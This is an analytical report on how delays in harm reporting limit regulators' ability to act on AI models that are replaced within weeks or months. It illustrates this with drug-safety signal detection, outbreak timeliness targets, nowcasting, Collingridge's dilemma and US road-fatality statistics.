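# Reporting Delays and How Fast Oversight Can Detect Harm from AI

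## The steps between a harm and an official figure

Reporting delay is the time between a harm and the moment when someone with the power to act on it finds out. Every regulator of products already in use faces such delays, because its staff are seldom present when a product hurts someone and depend on doctors, drivers, companies and injured people to report it. Medicines, cars and aircraft have had formal reporting channels for decades, but those for AI are much newer. When *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) surveyed the field, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, meaning models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. California and New York have since passed their own.

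Testing before release cannot replace these channels. Many of AI's risks depend on where and how people use it, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), and may appear only after release. For example, a company that adapts someone else's model can unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards.

### One case, from first symptom to remedy

An invented case illustrates the steps. A woman starts taking a new sleeping tablet, and on 3 March she begins to feel sick and tired because the tablet is damaging her liver. That same week, a pharmacist refuses to fill a man's prescription for the tablet because his liver is already weak. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses can give warning before anyone is hurt, if someone records them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,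 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI.

The woman blames her symptoms on a long winter and waits three weeks to see her doctor, who tests for viral hepatitis and finds nothing. In June she goes into hospital. No one suspects the tablet until late August, when a liver specialist reads through her list of medicines, months after people first knew she was ill.

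The specialist's email reaches the manufacturer on 1 September. This gives the company notice, meaning it has received information, verified or not, that starts its legal reporting clock. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) describes US rules for medicines under which a company must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 calendar days of anyone it employs receiving the information. The company files on 16 September, meeting the deadline. The reporting latency, which is the time from when a harm occurs to when a body able to act on it learns of it, is 197 days, and the deadline covered only the last 15.

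Those proportions are realistic. Hashiguchi and colleagues examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on six drugs, using data from 2002 to 2009. The median time from onset to report ranged from 99 to 125.5 days for drugs whose labels already mentioned the reaction, and from 173 to 327.5 days for the others. After the FDA issued public advisories about the three unlisted reactions, their medians fell to 16, 57 and 87 days, most plausibly because doctors now knew what to suspect. The study was small (one drug contributed only 28 relevant reports) and the reactions had drawn heavy press coverage, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the size of the gap.

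Someone at the agency codes the report, turning the specialist's sentences into standard terms that a computer can count. One kind of harm can be spread across several terms. To count severe liver injury, the same researchers had to pool six, and an analyst who searched for only one of them would have missed cases.

One coded report proves little, so agency staff look for a signal, meaning a set of reports that suggests a new link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to deserve investigation. A common test is the proportional reporting ratio. If 6 of the 300 reports about the sleeping tablet mention liver failure (2%), compared with 0.5% of the reports about all other drugs, the ratio is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. One usual threshold for a signal is a ratio above 2, with at least three reports and a statistical check against chance. A ratio above the threshold does not establish that the drug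 caused the harm. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024), staff must still validate the signal, confirm it, rank it against others and assess it before they recommend anything.

Suppose that the tablet's first victim fell ill in the November before the woman did, and that the agency recognises the pattern in the June of the year after her illness. The detection latency is then 19 months, measured from the first harm of a kind to the recognition that such harms form a pattern with a common cause. Late reports directly lengthen this latency. For pancreatitis in people taking the diabetes drug exenatide, Hashiguchi and colleagues found that a signal appeared 33 to 44 months after release, depending on the statistic. When they recalculated as if every late report had arrived 15 days after the reaction began, the signal appeared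 within the first five months. That assumption is generous, since somebody would have to recognise each reaction almost at once, but the result shows how much a few early reports can speed detection when the test needs only a handful of cases.

Next the agency wants to publish a figure for how dangerous the tablet is. Forty cases of liver failure among 50,000 users is a rate 100 times higher than forty among five million. To calculate a rate, the agency divides the number of harms by a denominator, which is the amount of use (miles, doses, flights, conversations) or, here, the number of users. The denominator often comes from a different organisation than the case reports do, and may arrive later or never. The reporting ratio above compares reports with other reports and needs no denominator, so an agency can have a signal long before it has a rate. The lack of a denominator is a serious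 problem for AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that without far more information on deployment, people will probably conclude from incident reports that AI is becoming more dangerous when it is only becoming more common.

Finally, the agency puts a warning on the label in December, six months after it recognised the pattern. Those six months are the response time, which runs from recognising a pattern to having a remedy in place. Good reporting does not guarantee a quick response. In the systematic review *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, the median interval from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. The interval was no shorter for drugs whose first reports came sooner. It includes detection as well as response, and milder measures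 may well have come earlier, since withdrawal is the most drastic remedy.

### What a deadline can and cannot hurry

Public health officials have gone further than most in timing these steps separately. Their "7-1-7" target allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the early response. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) applied the target to 1,435 events in Thailand. Officials detected 85% of the events on time, notified the authorities on time for 73% and completed the early response on time for 83%. Only 50% of events met all three targets, close to the 52% expected if the steps were independent (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 ≈ 0.52). In any process with several steps, each step can succeed in most cases even though half the cases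 fail at one or more of them.

The Thai figures also show how a legal deadline affects reporting. Thai law requires health workers to report 13 dangerous diseases, including Ebola and plague, within three hours. For these diseases, timely notification rose to 95% and timely response to 99%, but timely detection was 71%, lower than for events overall. These diseases may be harder to spot, and the deadline could not have sped up detection because it binds only people who already know they have something to report. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* covers 41 events in five other countries, where the slowest notification took 24 days and the slowest detection took 157.

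If nobody connects a harm to its cause, the reporting delay never ends. Under European rules, a report of a suspected drug reaction must include at least an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a suspect medicine. If the specialist had not read the woman's list of medicines, her liver failure would still have been recorded in a hospital file and perhaps on a death certificate, but no drug regulator would have received a report. Researchers can calculate a median delay only from reports that arrived, so the median would exclude her case and all others that were never reported.

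### Three ways to collect harm data

A complete count includes every event of a defined kind, whatever its cause, such as all deaths in a country's registers or all fatal crashes in its police files. It misses little because nobody has to suspect a product before an event is counted. But it is slow, because officials must wait for the last records before they can close the year. It is also limited to the details recorded on the form. If the crash form has no box for driver-assistance software, an accurate total may be useless for investigating that software.

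Most product regulators rely on reports that other people send in. A spontaneous report is one that a user, professional or company submits without being prompted by a systematic search. These reports can arrive within days and can describe problems that nobody thought to look for. But their number is a poor guide to the number of harms, because a newspaper article or class action lawsuit can prompt many reports even when the product is no more dangerous than before. European regulators call this stimulated reporting.

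Making reports compulsory helps with some of this. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) reports that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. A legal duty gives companies a reason to file, and to file in a standard form, but they can report only the incidents they hear about. Wei and Heim, however, doubt that one system can serve both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. Gailmard and colleagues worry that a broad or vague duty would overwhelm the agency with poor reports, and they would at first require reports only for a narrow class of severe events.

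Reporting can still come close to a full count under good conditions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of 91% coverage for collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, where at least ten other systems supplement the main one. A bird in an engine is an easy case, though, because the crew notices it and nobody has to work out the cause.

Active surveillance, which means regularly searching for harm without waiting for a report, generally finds more of it. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, by German, Lee and colleagues, describes how Kentucky health officials solicited reports of hepatitis A in 1983, spending about $4,300 on staff and telephone calls. They found nine cases that the ordinary system would have missed and prevented an estimated seven more by treating those patients' contacts. In another comparison the paper cites, active surveillance found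 more cases but was no faster.

Widening the search for cases can also raise more false alarms. Suppose a system catches A true cases, receives B reports that turn out to be wrong, and misses C cases. Its sensitivity is A/(A+C), and the share of its reports that are genuine is A/(A+B). A wider search reduces C but tends to increase B, so investigators spend more of their time on false reports.

AI companies already run a form of active surveillance that no drug company could match, screening conversations with automated classifiers as they happen and reviewing the logs afterwards. Yet people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in one analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues. When monitors do detect a problem, the company learns of it first, and the regulator's reporting latency lasts until the company tells it.

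### Harms without a date

All the intervals defined above need a starting point, so they assume something like an acute harm. The invented patient had a first day of symptoms, and a crash has a time and place, usually recorded by a police officer. But if a teenager comes to depend on a chatbot over a year and drops her friends, no single day is the day of the harm. Her parents might date it from a bad school report, and the company might see only a regular customer in its logs.

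Harm from biased decisions can be hard to date and count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the scandal as an example of "temporal ambiguities", where editors cannot easily say when the harm happened or how many events it comprised. Each accusation has a date, but a family cannot tell from a single letter that the algorithm treats people like them worse than others. Someone has to compare many decisions to find that out, and they need to know how many decisions were made about each group.

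Existing records of AI harm are biased towards acute harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses two public databases whose editors define an incident as a single event, which one of them specifies must be "sudden". The paper acknowledges that harms which build up over months or years are unlikely to appear in these databases. The press does report diffuse harms, often in articles about a trend. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats such composite stories as a problem when counting discrete incidents, which is reasonable for that purpose but unhelpful to anyone concerned about the trend. Official forms do not resolve this problem either. The European Commission's draft template asks for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it formally defines none of them.

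Epidemiologists have two ways to work around a missing date. For a disease that is always present, the 7-1-7 method dates an outbreak from the day when cases rise above their usual level. This depends on knowing the usual level, so using it for dependence on chatbots would require having measured dependence before it rose. The other way is to monitor exposure instead of illness. German and colleagues suggest that for a slow harm, quick data on exposure may matter more than quick reports of cases. They give the example of children with raised lead in their blood but no symptoms, where health workers trace and remove the source without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

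The same guidelines describe a study of *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery and spreads easily from person to person. Health officials learned of the typical case 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected other people, who could have infected others in turn. For a drug reaction, 11 days would be very fast. With any technology, a delay is too long if people learn of a harm too late to change the outcome. That depends on what the harm does in the meantime and, for a product whose maker keeps replacing it, on whether the version that caused the harm is still in use when the report arrives.

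## How much delay is too much

Doctors may prescribe a sleeping tablet for decades, so a regulator who takes two years to act on its dangers can still prevent most of the harm. But if a company replaces a version of its chatbot after three months, acting after two years would be too late to prevent any of the harm from a defect found only in that version. A simple formula compares the delay with the life of the product.

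Let L be the total delay from the first harm to the remedy. It is the sum of all the steps, or detection latency plus response time. Let T be the length of time for which people use a given version. If use is steady and the harm begins on the day of release, harm builds up evenly, and a remedy on day L prevents whatever would have come after it:

share of harm still avoidable = max(0, 1 − L/T)

The "max" keeps the share from falling below zero when L is longer than T.

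For the invented sleeping tablet, recognising the pattern took 19 months and changing the label took six, so L is 25 months. If the tablet sells for 20 years, about 90% of the harm is avoidable (1 − 25/240). For an AI version with a life of 90 days, L is 29 days if the company reports the first harm within 15 days and the remedy takes two more weeks, so 68% of the harm is avoidable. If L is 15 months, none is avoidable, and the company has replaced the version about five times by then.

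Twenty-nine days is optimistic, because someone would have to connect the first harm to the software immediately, and a single report would have to be enough to act on. Fifteen months is not especially pessimistic, since the exenatide signal described above took more than twice as long to appear.

### How long a version lasts

Even 90 days can be too long for the leading chatbots of late 2026, because developers may replace a model sooner. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, one of its cheaper models, with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Sol followed 49 days later. Google released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

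A count of releases can overstate turnover, though, since a company may add a new model without retiring any older ones. Release speed also varies within a company. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reported that the last two of those small, fast models came out three weeks apart, while the flagship Google had promised for June still had not been released in September.

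Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is a public table of when the company withdraws its models. The earliest retirement dates for current models appear to fall exactly a year after release. If so, five successive versions of Claude Opus came out 70, 42, 57 and 60 days apart, an average of 57. But Anthropic kept selling older models after newer ones came out, with Claude Opus 4.1 available for 12 months in total and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14.

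T therefore has two plausible values for the same product, and they lead to very different answers. The table applies the steady-use formula to both. The middle column uses a delay of 197 days, which is how long news of the invented patient's liver damage took to reach the regulator.

| What T measures | T | Avoidable if L = 29 days | Avoidable if L = 197 days | Avoidable if L = 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
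| GPT-6 Sol, release to replacement | 7 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, release to replacement | 49 days | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus, average gap between versions | 57 days | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, release to withdrawal | 365 days | 92% | 46% | 0% |

The right value depends on who is using the model. A company can move everyone who uses its own app to a new version overnight, but a business that has built a particular version into its software can keep using it until the company withdraws it. So a harm to a teenager chatting in the app may belong in the upper rows, and a harm from a hospital's scheduling tool in the bottom row.

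### When use is growing

Few new products have steady use. Suppose instead that use doubles every d days. The share of a version's total use that has already happened by day L is then

(2^(L/d) − 1) / (2^(T/d) − 1)

With d = 30 and T = 90, if there is one unit of use in the first month, there are two in the second and four in the third, or seven in total. By day 29, only 14% of the use has happened, compared with 32% when use is steady. By day 60, three of the seven units have happened, or 43%.

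Delay does much more harm in absolute terms when use is growing, even though a smaller share of the harm has happened by any given date. If two versions start with the same number of users, and one stays steady while the other doubles every month, postponing the remedy from day 30 to day 60 exposes people to 30 more days of use at the starting level in the steady case and the equivalent of about 87 in the growing one. Early detection also prevents more harm when use is growing, because most of the use is still to come. A remedy on day 29 prevents the equivalent of about 61 days of use at the starting level in the steady case and about 262 in the growing one. In the growing version, each week of delay also adds more harm than the week before, with the first week accounting for 2.5% of the total and the last week for 17%.

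Shao reports that the service through which developers use Google's models rose from processing 16 billion to 22 billion tokens (small chunks of text) a minute in one quarter. At that rate, use doubles in about 200 days, and 29% of the total use of a version that runs for 90 days would have happened by day 29, close to the figure for steady use. But these data cover one company over one quarter, and tokens measure the amount of work done, which can rise without putting more people at risk.

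A company-wide total also doesn't show how use of each version changes. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* describes how Google made Gemini 3 Pro available at launch in its chatbot app and in the AI summaries at the top of its search results. A version released this way can start near its full audience and then lose users to its successor. If use halves every 30 days (d = −30 in the formula), 56% of a 90-day version's use happens by day 29.

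With the same 29-day delay, a regulator can therefore miss 14%, 32% or 56% of the harm. The release date alone is not enough to tell which, so the regulator would have to get usage figures for each version from the company.

### Waiting for enough cases

The calculations so far assume that the first harm is enough to raise the alarm. Overseers usually have to wait for several, and the wait depends on how often the harm happens and how many people use the product.

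A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If n uses have passed without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So if none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

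A fleet of 3,000 self-driving cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover 54 million miles in 90 days. If nobody dies, the company can say only that the death rate is probably below one per 18 million miles. A chatbot with 100 million users, each having one conversation a day, would have nine billion conversations in the same period. If no harm is reported, the rate of harm is probably below one in three billion conversations. These bounds are meaningful only if someone would have noticed the harm, which is likely for a fatal crash and much less likely for bad medical advice.

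When harms do occur, the average wait for k reports is

k / (rate × use × share reported)

The reporting-ratio test in drug safety usually requires at least three reports. If a defect in the cars causes one serious crash every 10 million miles, and every such crash is reported to the regulator, a fleet that drives 600,000 miles a day will have 0.06 crashes a day and take 50 days on average to produce three reports. If the chatbot also causes one serious harm per 10 million conversations, but only one harm in 100 is reported, then 100 million conversations a day will lead to ten harms a day and one report every ten days. Three reports will take 30 days on average.

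The chatbot's defect is detected sooner than the cars', but after far more people have been harmed. By the third report, the cars have had three crashes and the chatbot has harmed about 300 people. The expected number of harms by the kth report is k divided by the share of harms reported. A larger user base makes reports arrive sooner but doesn't change how many people are hurt by the time the kth one arrives. For a given k, only better reporting lowers that number. If one in ten of the chatbot's harms led to a report, the wait would fall to three days and the number of people hurt to 30.

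Adding the same 29 days for reporting and response gives L = 79 days for the cars and 59 for the chatbot, counted from release. If a version lasts 90 days and use is steady, 12% of the harm is still avoidable for the cars and 34% for the chatbot. During those 29 days, the cars would have about two more crashes and the chatbot would harm another 290 people.

These are averages, and the time it takes to receive a few reports varies widely. In one case out of ten, the third crash report would take more than 88 days to arrive, almost the whole life of the version. The formula also works only for distinctive harms. Among 100 million people, many become depressed or lose their savings every day for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so three reports of depression among users would not suggest that a chatbot was the cause. To find such an effect, an analyst has to know how many cases to expect without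 the chatbot, and detection takes longer.

### Why the latest figures look safest

Once reports start to arrive, counts for the most recent months are too low, since some harms have not been reported yet. Older months have had more time for reports to come in, so a chart of harms by date slopes downwards at the end even if nothing has improved. Statisticians call this right truncation, because the missing cases are at the right-hand edge of the chart. Mistaking the drop for improvement is particularly tempting when a product changes often. The newest version always has the most incomplete record, and its maker can sincerely present that record as progress.

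Nowcasting is a way to correct for the missing reports. Insurers needed a similar correction to set aside money for accidents that had happened but had not yet led to a claim. *Nowcast-It* traces one widely used method to an actuary's 1986 proposal, which epidemiologists later used for HIV, Ebola and COVID-19. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. The analyst uses past records to estimate what share of reports normally arrives after each length of delay, then divides the reports received so far by the share that should have arrived.

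Suppose that 40% of reports about some harm normally arrive in the month when it happens, 30% in the next month, 20% in the month after that and the last 10% a month later. An analyst looking at the file on 31 May might see this:

| Month of harm | Reports received by 31 May | Share expected by then | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| February | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| March | 18 | 90% | 20 |
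| April | 14 | 70% | 20 |
| May | 12 | 40% | 30 |

The raw count falls by 40% between February and May, while the nowcast is flat until April and then rises by 50%. A regulator relying on the raw count might close the investigation in the month the problem got worse.

An analyst who counts cases by the day the report arrived can make the opposite mistake. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* estimates that the number of people falling ill there levelled off at around 20 March 2020 and then began to drop. Daily reports were still climbing steeply at that point, because reports arriving in a given week described infections from earlier weeks. For the same reason, complaints about an AI system could keep rising after the company had fixed it.

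A nowcast's accuracy depends on the delay pattern it assumes. The estimate of 30 for May rests on only 12 reports, and one report more or fewer would change it by 2.5. To show the uncertainty, Johnson and colleagues rerun the method as if on earlier dates and measure how far off its estimates were. Their basic method also assumes that delays stay the same, but they often change when a harm gets public attention. As described earlier, reports to the FDA about three drug reactions arrived much faster after the agency issued public warnings. If a news story in May had prompted people to report sooner, so that 60% of reports arrived in the first month, the same 12 reports would imply 20 harms and no increase.

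Rapid releases can leave too little data for a nowcast. By default, Johnson and colleagues' software uses a stretch of data three times as long as the longest delay. If reports take up to three months to arrive, it needs nine months of history, and few AI versions stay current for that long. The software also lets an analyst borrow the delay pattern from another set of data, such as reports on the previous version, which seems reasonable as long as the same kinds of people are reporting through the same channels. The 30 in the table is an estimate of eventual reports. A nowcast can't include harms that nobody will ever report, so the number of people hurt could be many times higher.

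### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for evidence allows harm in the meantime, and it also makes a technology harder to change, because people come to rely on it. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, made this the central problem of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new and easy to control, not enough is known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

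Heavy use causes both halves of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become evident only after people have deployed a technology, scaled it up and built it into economic life. In the calculations above, heavy use produces the third report quickly but also makes the remedy disruptive.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, complain that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". For a single version, the formulas give one possible answer. It is too early to act with confidence until enough reports have arrived, and too late once L exceeds T. The dilemma is real, but whether it leaves any time to act depends on the values involved. It does in the chatbot example, where the third report arrives on day 30, the remedy is in place on day 59 and the version stays in use until day 90.

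Collingridge still hoped to keep technology controllable, and Genus and Stirling describe several ways he proposed to do so. These include keeping alternatives open and choosing options with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. He also favoured technology that is insensitive to error, where people can discover and correct a mistake quickly and it makes little difference to the final result.

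By these standards, a single version of an AI model is unusually easy to control. A company that can replace a model after a week for commercial reasons can presumably do so for safety reasons. But businesses that depend on the model need more time to adjust. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws a publicly released model, and advises them to test their software with a replacement well in advance. This is routine notice, not an emergency procedure, but it is slightly longer than the average gap between versions of Claude Opus. Collingridge called this kind of dependence "entrenchment". It can grow even while the product changes every two months, because customers who switch versions rarely stop using AI.

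Competition also makes it harder to pause or change course. Collingridge thought it could narrow the options under consideration, as rivals concentrate on improving one approach and stop examining others. Between 21 September and 6 October 2026, Artificial Analysis published articles on new models from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. If one of these companies had paused during those two weeks to investigate a handful of reports, its four competitors would have moved ahead with new models.

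Liebert and Schmidt's deeper objection is that the dilemma treats control as something that outsiders such as politicians apply to a technology. They want the people who develop the technology to count as participants too. This matters for AI because the developer often learns of a problem first and can change the model itself. But the developer has commercial reasons to keep selling the model, so its shorter L helps only if it chooses to act.

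### When the version has already gone

Oversight slower than one release interval can still be useful, even though the formula gives zero. Zero is correct for a defect that exists in only one version, because by the time the regulator investigates, hardly anyone uses that version.

Many defects, however, carry over at least partly to the next version. Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, fell only from 60% for GPT-6 Sol to 54% for its replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol.

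To extend the formula to later versions, suppose that every version has the same amount of use and causes a fraction q of the harm caused by the version before. The harm from successive versions is proportional to 1, q, q² and so on, so after m releases a share q^m of the total is still to come. With a new version every 90 days, a 15-month delay spans five releases. If q is 0.9, 59% of the harm is still avoidable after that delay, whereas the original formula gave zero. If q is 0.5, 3% is still avoidable.

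So the value of slow oversight depends heavily on q, and one comparison between two models released a week apart is weak evidence of what q is. Guessing is also common across language models, which makes it one of the defects more likely to persist. A fault in one safety filter might disappear at the next update, or come back two updates later. Running the same test on every version would show which defects persist, and late reports are useful because they show which tests to run.

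Testing the old version for comparison may be harder. Anthropic says one drawback of retiring models is that researchers lose access to them for comparative studies. If the company withdraws a model 12 months after release and a report about it arrives three months later, outside investigators can no longer check whether the model behaved as described. Anthropic could still check, because it has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

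Late evidence can also improve the rules for products that do not yet exist. Collingridge thought that people could avoid big mistakes by learning from a class of similar decisions, even when they knew little about the particular technology. Growth strengthens this argument, because when use keeps doubling at a steady rate, each doubling period holds about as much use as all the earlier ones together. A safety standard that comes 15 months late can therefore still apply to most of the use that will ever take place. A late standard doesn't help the people whom the old version harmed, and one based on old failures may miss new ones. But a delay longer than the release interval only rules out fixing the version that caused the first harm.

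### Harms that cannot be undone

All of these formulas add up harms and calculate how many are still to come. This works even for deaths, which are irreversible, because a remedy can still prevent later ones. A regulator can therefore sensibly compare a 29-day delay with a 60-day one.

It does not work if the first event does most or all of the damage. If a chatbot gives someone the missing step in a recipe for a toxin and that person posts it online, correcting the chatbot will not remove the recipe. If a company publishes a model's weights and thousands of people download them, it cannot withdraw the copies. Once an engineered disease begins to spread, it would keep causing harm whatever happened to the software that helped design it. In such cases, the share of harm still avoidable may be close to zero as soon as the event happens, however short L is.

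A good record can't provide much reassurance either. Suppose a regulator wants the chance of one such event during a version's life to be below 1%. If the version will have N uses, the rate per use must be below 0.01/N. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 300 × N uses without an event, which is 300 times as many as the version will ever have. For the chatbot with nine billion conversations, that is 2.7 trillion conversations. The evidence has to come from sources other than the record of harm, such as near misses, tests before release or an understanding of how the system works.

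Acting on evidence of that kind means acting before anyone has been hurt. The European Environment Agency, in its lessons for applying the precautionary principle, advises officials to step in once they have good reason to worry, instead of studying a problem indefinitely. Collingridge went further and advised people to avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. Liebert and Schmidt warn that anyone who took his criteria seriously might develop no new technology at all. Their objection is strong against a general rule, since almost every product could conceivably lead to disaster, but much weaker when testers have already seen a model supply most of a dangerous recipe. In that case, waiting for a harm report would mean waiting for the harm that the report was supposed to prevent.

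## National counts of road deaths

Road deaths are among the easiest harms to count, because each one results in a death certificate and usually a police report. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has counted them since 1975 in its Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS).

### From the crash to the final file

The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) includes a crash if it involves a motor vehicle on a road open to the public and someone dies within 30 days. If a driver hits a tree on 10 January and dies in hospital on 2 February, 23 days later, the death counts. According to NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System Analytical User's Manual, 1975-2023* (2025), a state employee called a FARS analyst then collects the police crash report, the death certificate, the coroner's report, the ambulance record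 and the driver's licensing history. The analyst turns these into more than 140 coded items, and software checks the entries for impossible or inconsistent values.

NHTSA releases each year's data twice. The first version, the Annual Report File, covers a full year of deaths. About a year later, NHTSA replaces it with a final file that adds late cases and corrections, some of them from outside sources that are slow to reply. These revisions change the total very little. For 2023, it rose from 40,901 to 41,025, an increase of 0.3%.

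The first wait is much longer than one would expect from the paperwork for one crash. According to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, the agency created the 2023 file in September 2024 but did not publish that volume of tables until August 2025. In December 2025 it was still using a projection for 2024, but it had a full count by 1 April 2026, when the U.S. Department of Transportation published *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

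| Year of death | Milestone | Date | Wait after a death on 1 January | Wait after a death on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First full file created | September 2024 | 20 months | 8 months |
| 2023 | Full tables published | August 2025 | 31 months | 19 months |
| 2024 | Full count available | By 1 April 2026 | 27 months | 15 months |
| 2025 | Full count expected | Early 2027 | At least 24 months | At least 12 months |

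These are delays in publication. The reporting latency, as defined earlier, is shorter because NHTSA staff receive quick, unpublished notifications of deaths.

Some states finish their own records sooner. Wisconsin State Patrol's *Finalization of 2023 Crash Data (Draft)* (2024) set a target of May 2024 for finalizing the state's 2023 crash data, about four months before NHTSA created the national file. One state's plan is weak evidence, and a state crash file may need fewer outside documents than FARS does. A national count also cannot be completed until the slowest of 52 jurisdictions (the states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico) has finished, so speeding up most of them might not make the count much faster.

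### Estimates within months

NHTSA publishes projected totals of road deaths long before the full file is ready. These projections rely on two faster sources, neither public. States report deaths quickly through a programme called Early Notification. NHTSA separately receives the Monthly Fatality Counts, which give totals in the middle of each month for all the earlier months of the year.

Quick counts tend to be incomplete. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) explains that statisticians use data going back to 2003 to model how the quick counts relate to the number that ends up in FARS, for each month and each of ten regions. They then apply that relationship to the latest counts, so the result is a kind of nowcast.

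The method for individual states is cruder. Suppose the model estimates 400 deaths in one month for the region containing Arizona, California and Hawaii. Early notifications total 360, of which 90 are from Arizona. Arizona's estimate is 90/360 of 400, or 100. This assumes that all three states are equally far behind. If California was slower than usual that month, Arizona's figure will be too high.

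NHTSA released its estimate for the first half of 2025 on 16 September, 11 weeks after the period ended. The nine-month estimate followed in December and the full-year estimate in April 2026. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) covers January to March 2026 and came out in July. A death in January 2026 was therefore included in a published national estimate about six months later. At the pace of the 2024 data, a full count would come out roughly 20 months after that estimate.

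Recent estimates have also been accurate. The table compares four of them with later figures, using quarterly totals from the April 2026 report. The nine-month figures come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities for The First 9 Months* (2025).

| Period | Estimate | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 18,680 | 18,681 (full count) | Less than 0.1% |
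| January–September 2024 | 29,245 | 29,186 (full count) | −0.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 17,140 | 17,175 (newer estimate) | +0.2% |
| January–September 2025 | 27,365 | 27,230 (newer estimate) | −0.5% |

This makes NHTSA's first estimates look a little more accurate than they are. NHTSA made the nine-month projection for 2024 as part of its full-year estimate, with several more months of data than a first estimate would have. The 2025 figures are first estimates, but so far NHTSA can compare them only with its own revisions. Deaths also fell steadily in both years, without sudden changes.

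### The rise of 2020 and 2021

A sudden change is a harder test. US road deaths rose 19%, from 36,355 in 2019 to 43,230 in 2021.

Driving in the United States became more dangerous early in the pandemic, before the number of deaths rose. In the second quarter of 2020, 9,164 people died, almost the same number as a year earlier, but the death rate rose from 1.09 to 1.43 per 100 million vehicle miles. This implies that Americans were driving about a quarter less, so the count alone did not show the increased danger. Traffic then picked up, and deaths in the third quarter were 13.6% higher than a year before. The year-over-year increase reached 21.7% in the second quarter of 2021, the largest for any quarter on record.

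NHTSA's published series gives the final counts for these years, so it can't show how good the projections were at the time. But it can show what estimates as quick and accurate as the recent ones would have revealed. If NHTSA had followed its 2025 timetable in 2020, it would have published a first-half estimate in September, early enough to reveal the higher death rate if the mileage data were ready. The nine-month estimate in December would have included the jump in deaths. In those nine months 28,423 people died, 5.2% more than in the same months of 2019. Only an error about ten times the largest one in the table would have hidden that increase.

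If the full count for 2020 had taken as long as the count for 2024, it would have come out around the start of April 2022. Deaths began rising year on year in 2020 and rose for seven quarters in a row, until 31 March 2022, so the full count for the first year of the rise would have come out just as the rise ended.

The real estimates may have been less accurate than this calculation suggests. Like other nowcasts, the model relies on past reporting delays, and a pandemic that closes offices could easily change how long reports take. The model is therefore most likely to fail in unusual periods, when people most need it.

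Even with a perfectly accurate early total, officials know only that more people are dying. To find out why, they need to know who died and in what kind of crash, and those details come later. NHTSA published its breakdown for 2025, *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), three months after the national total.

### Whether the software was driving

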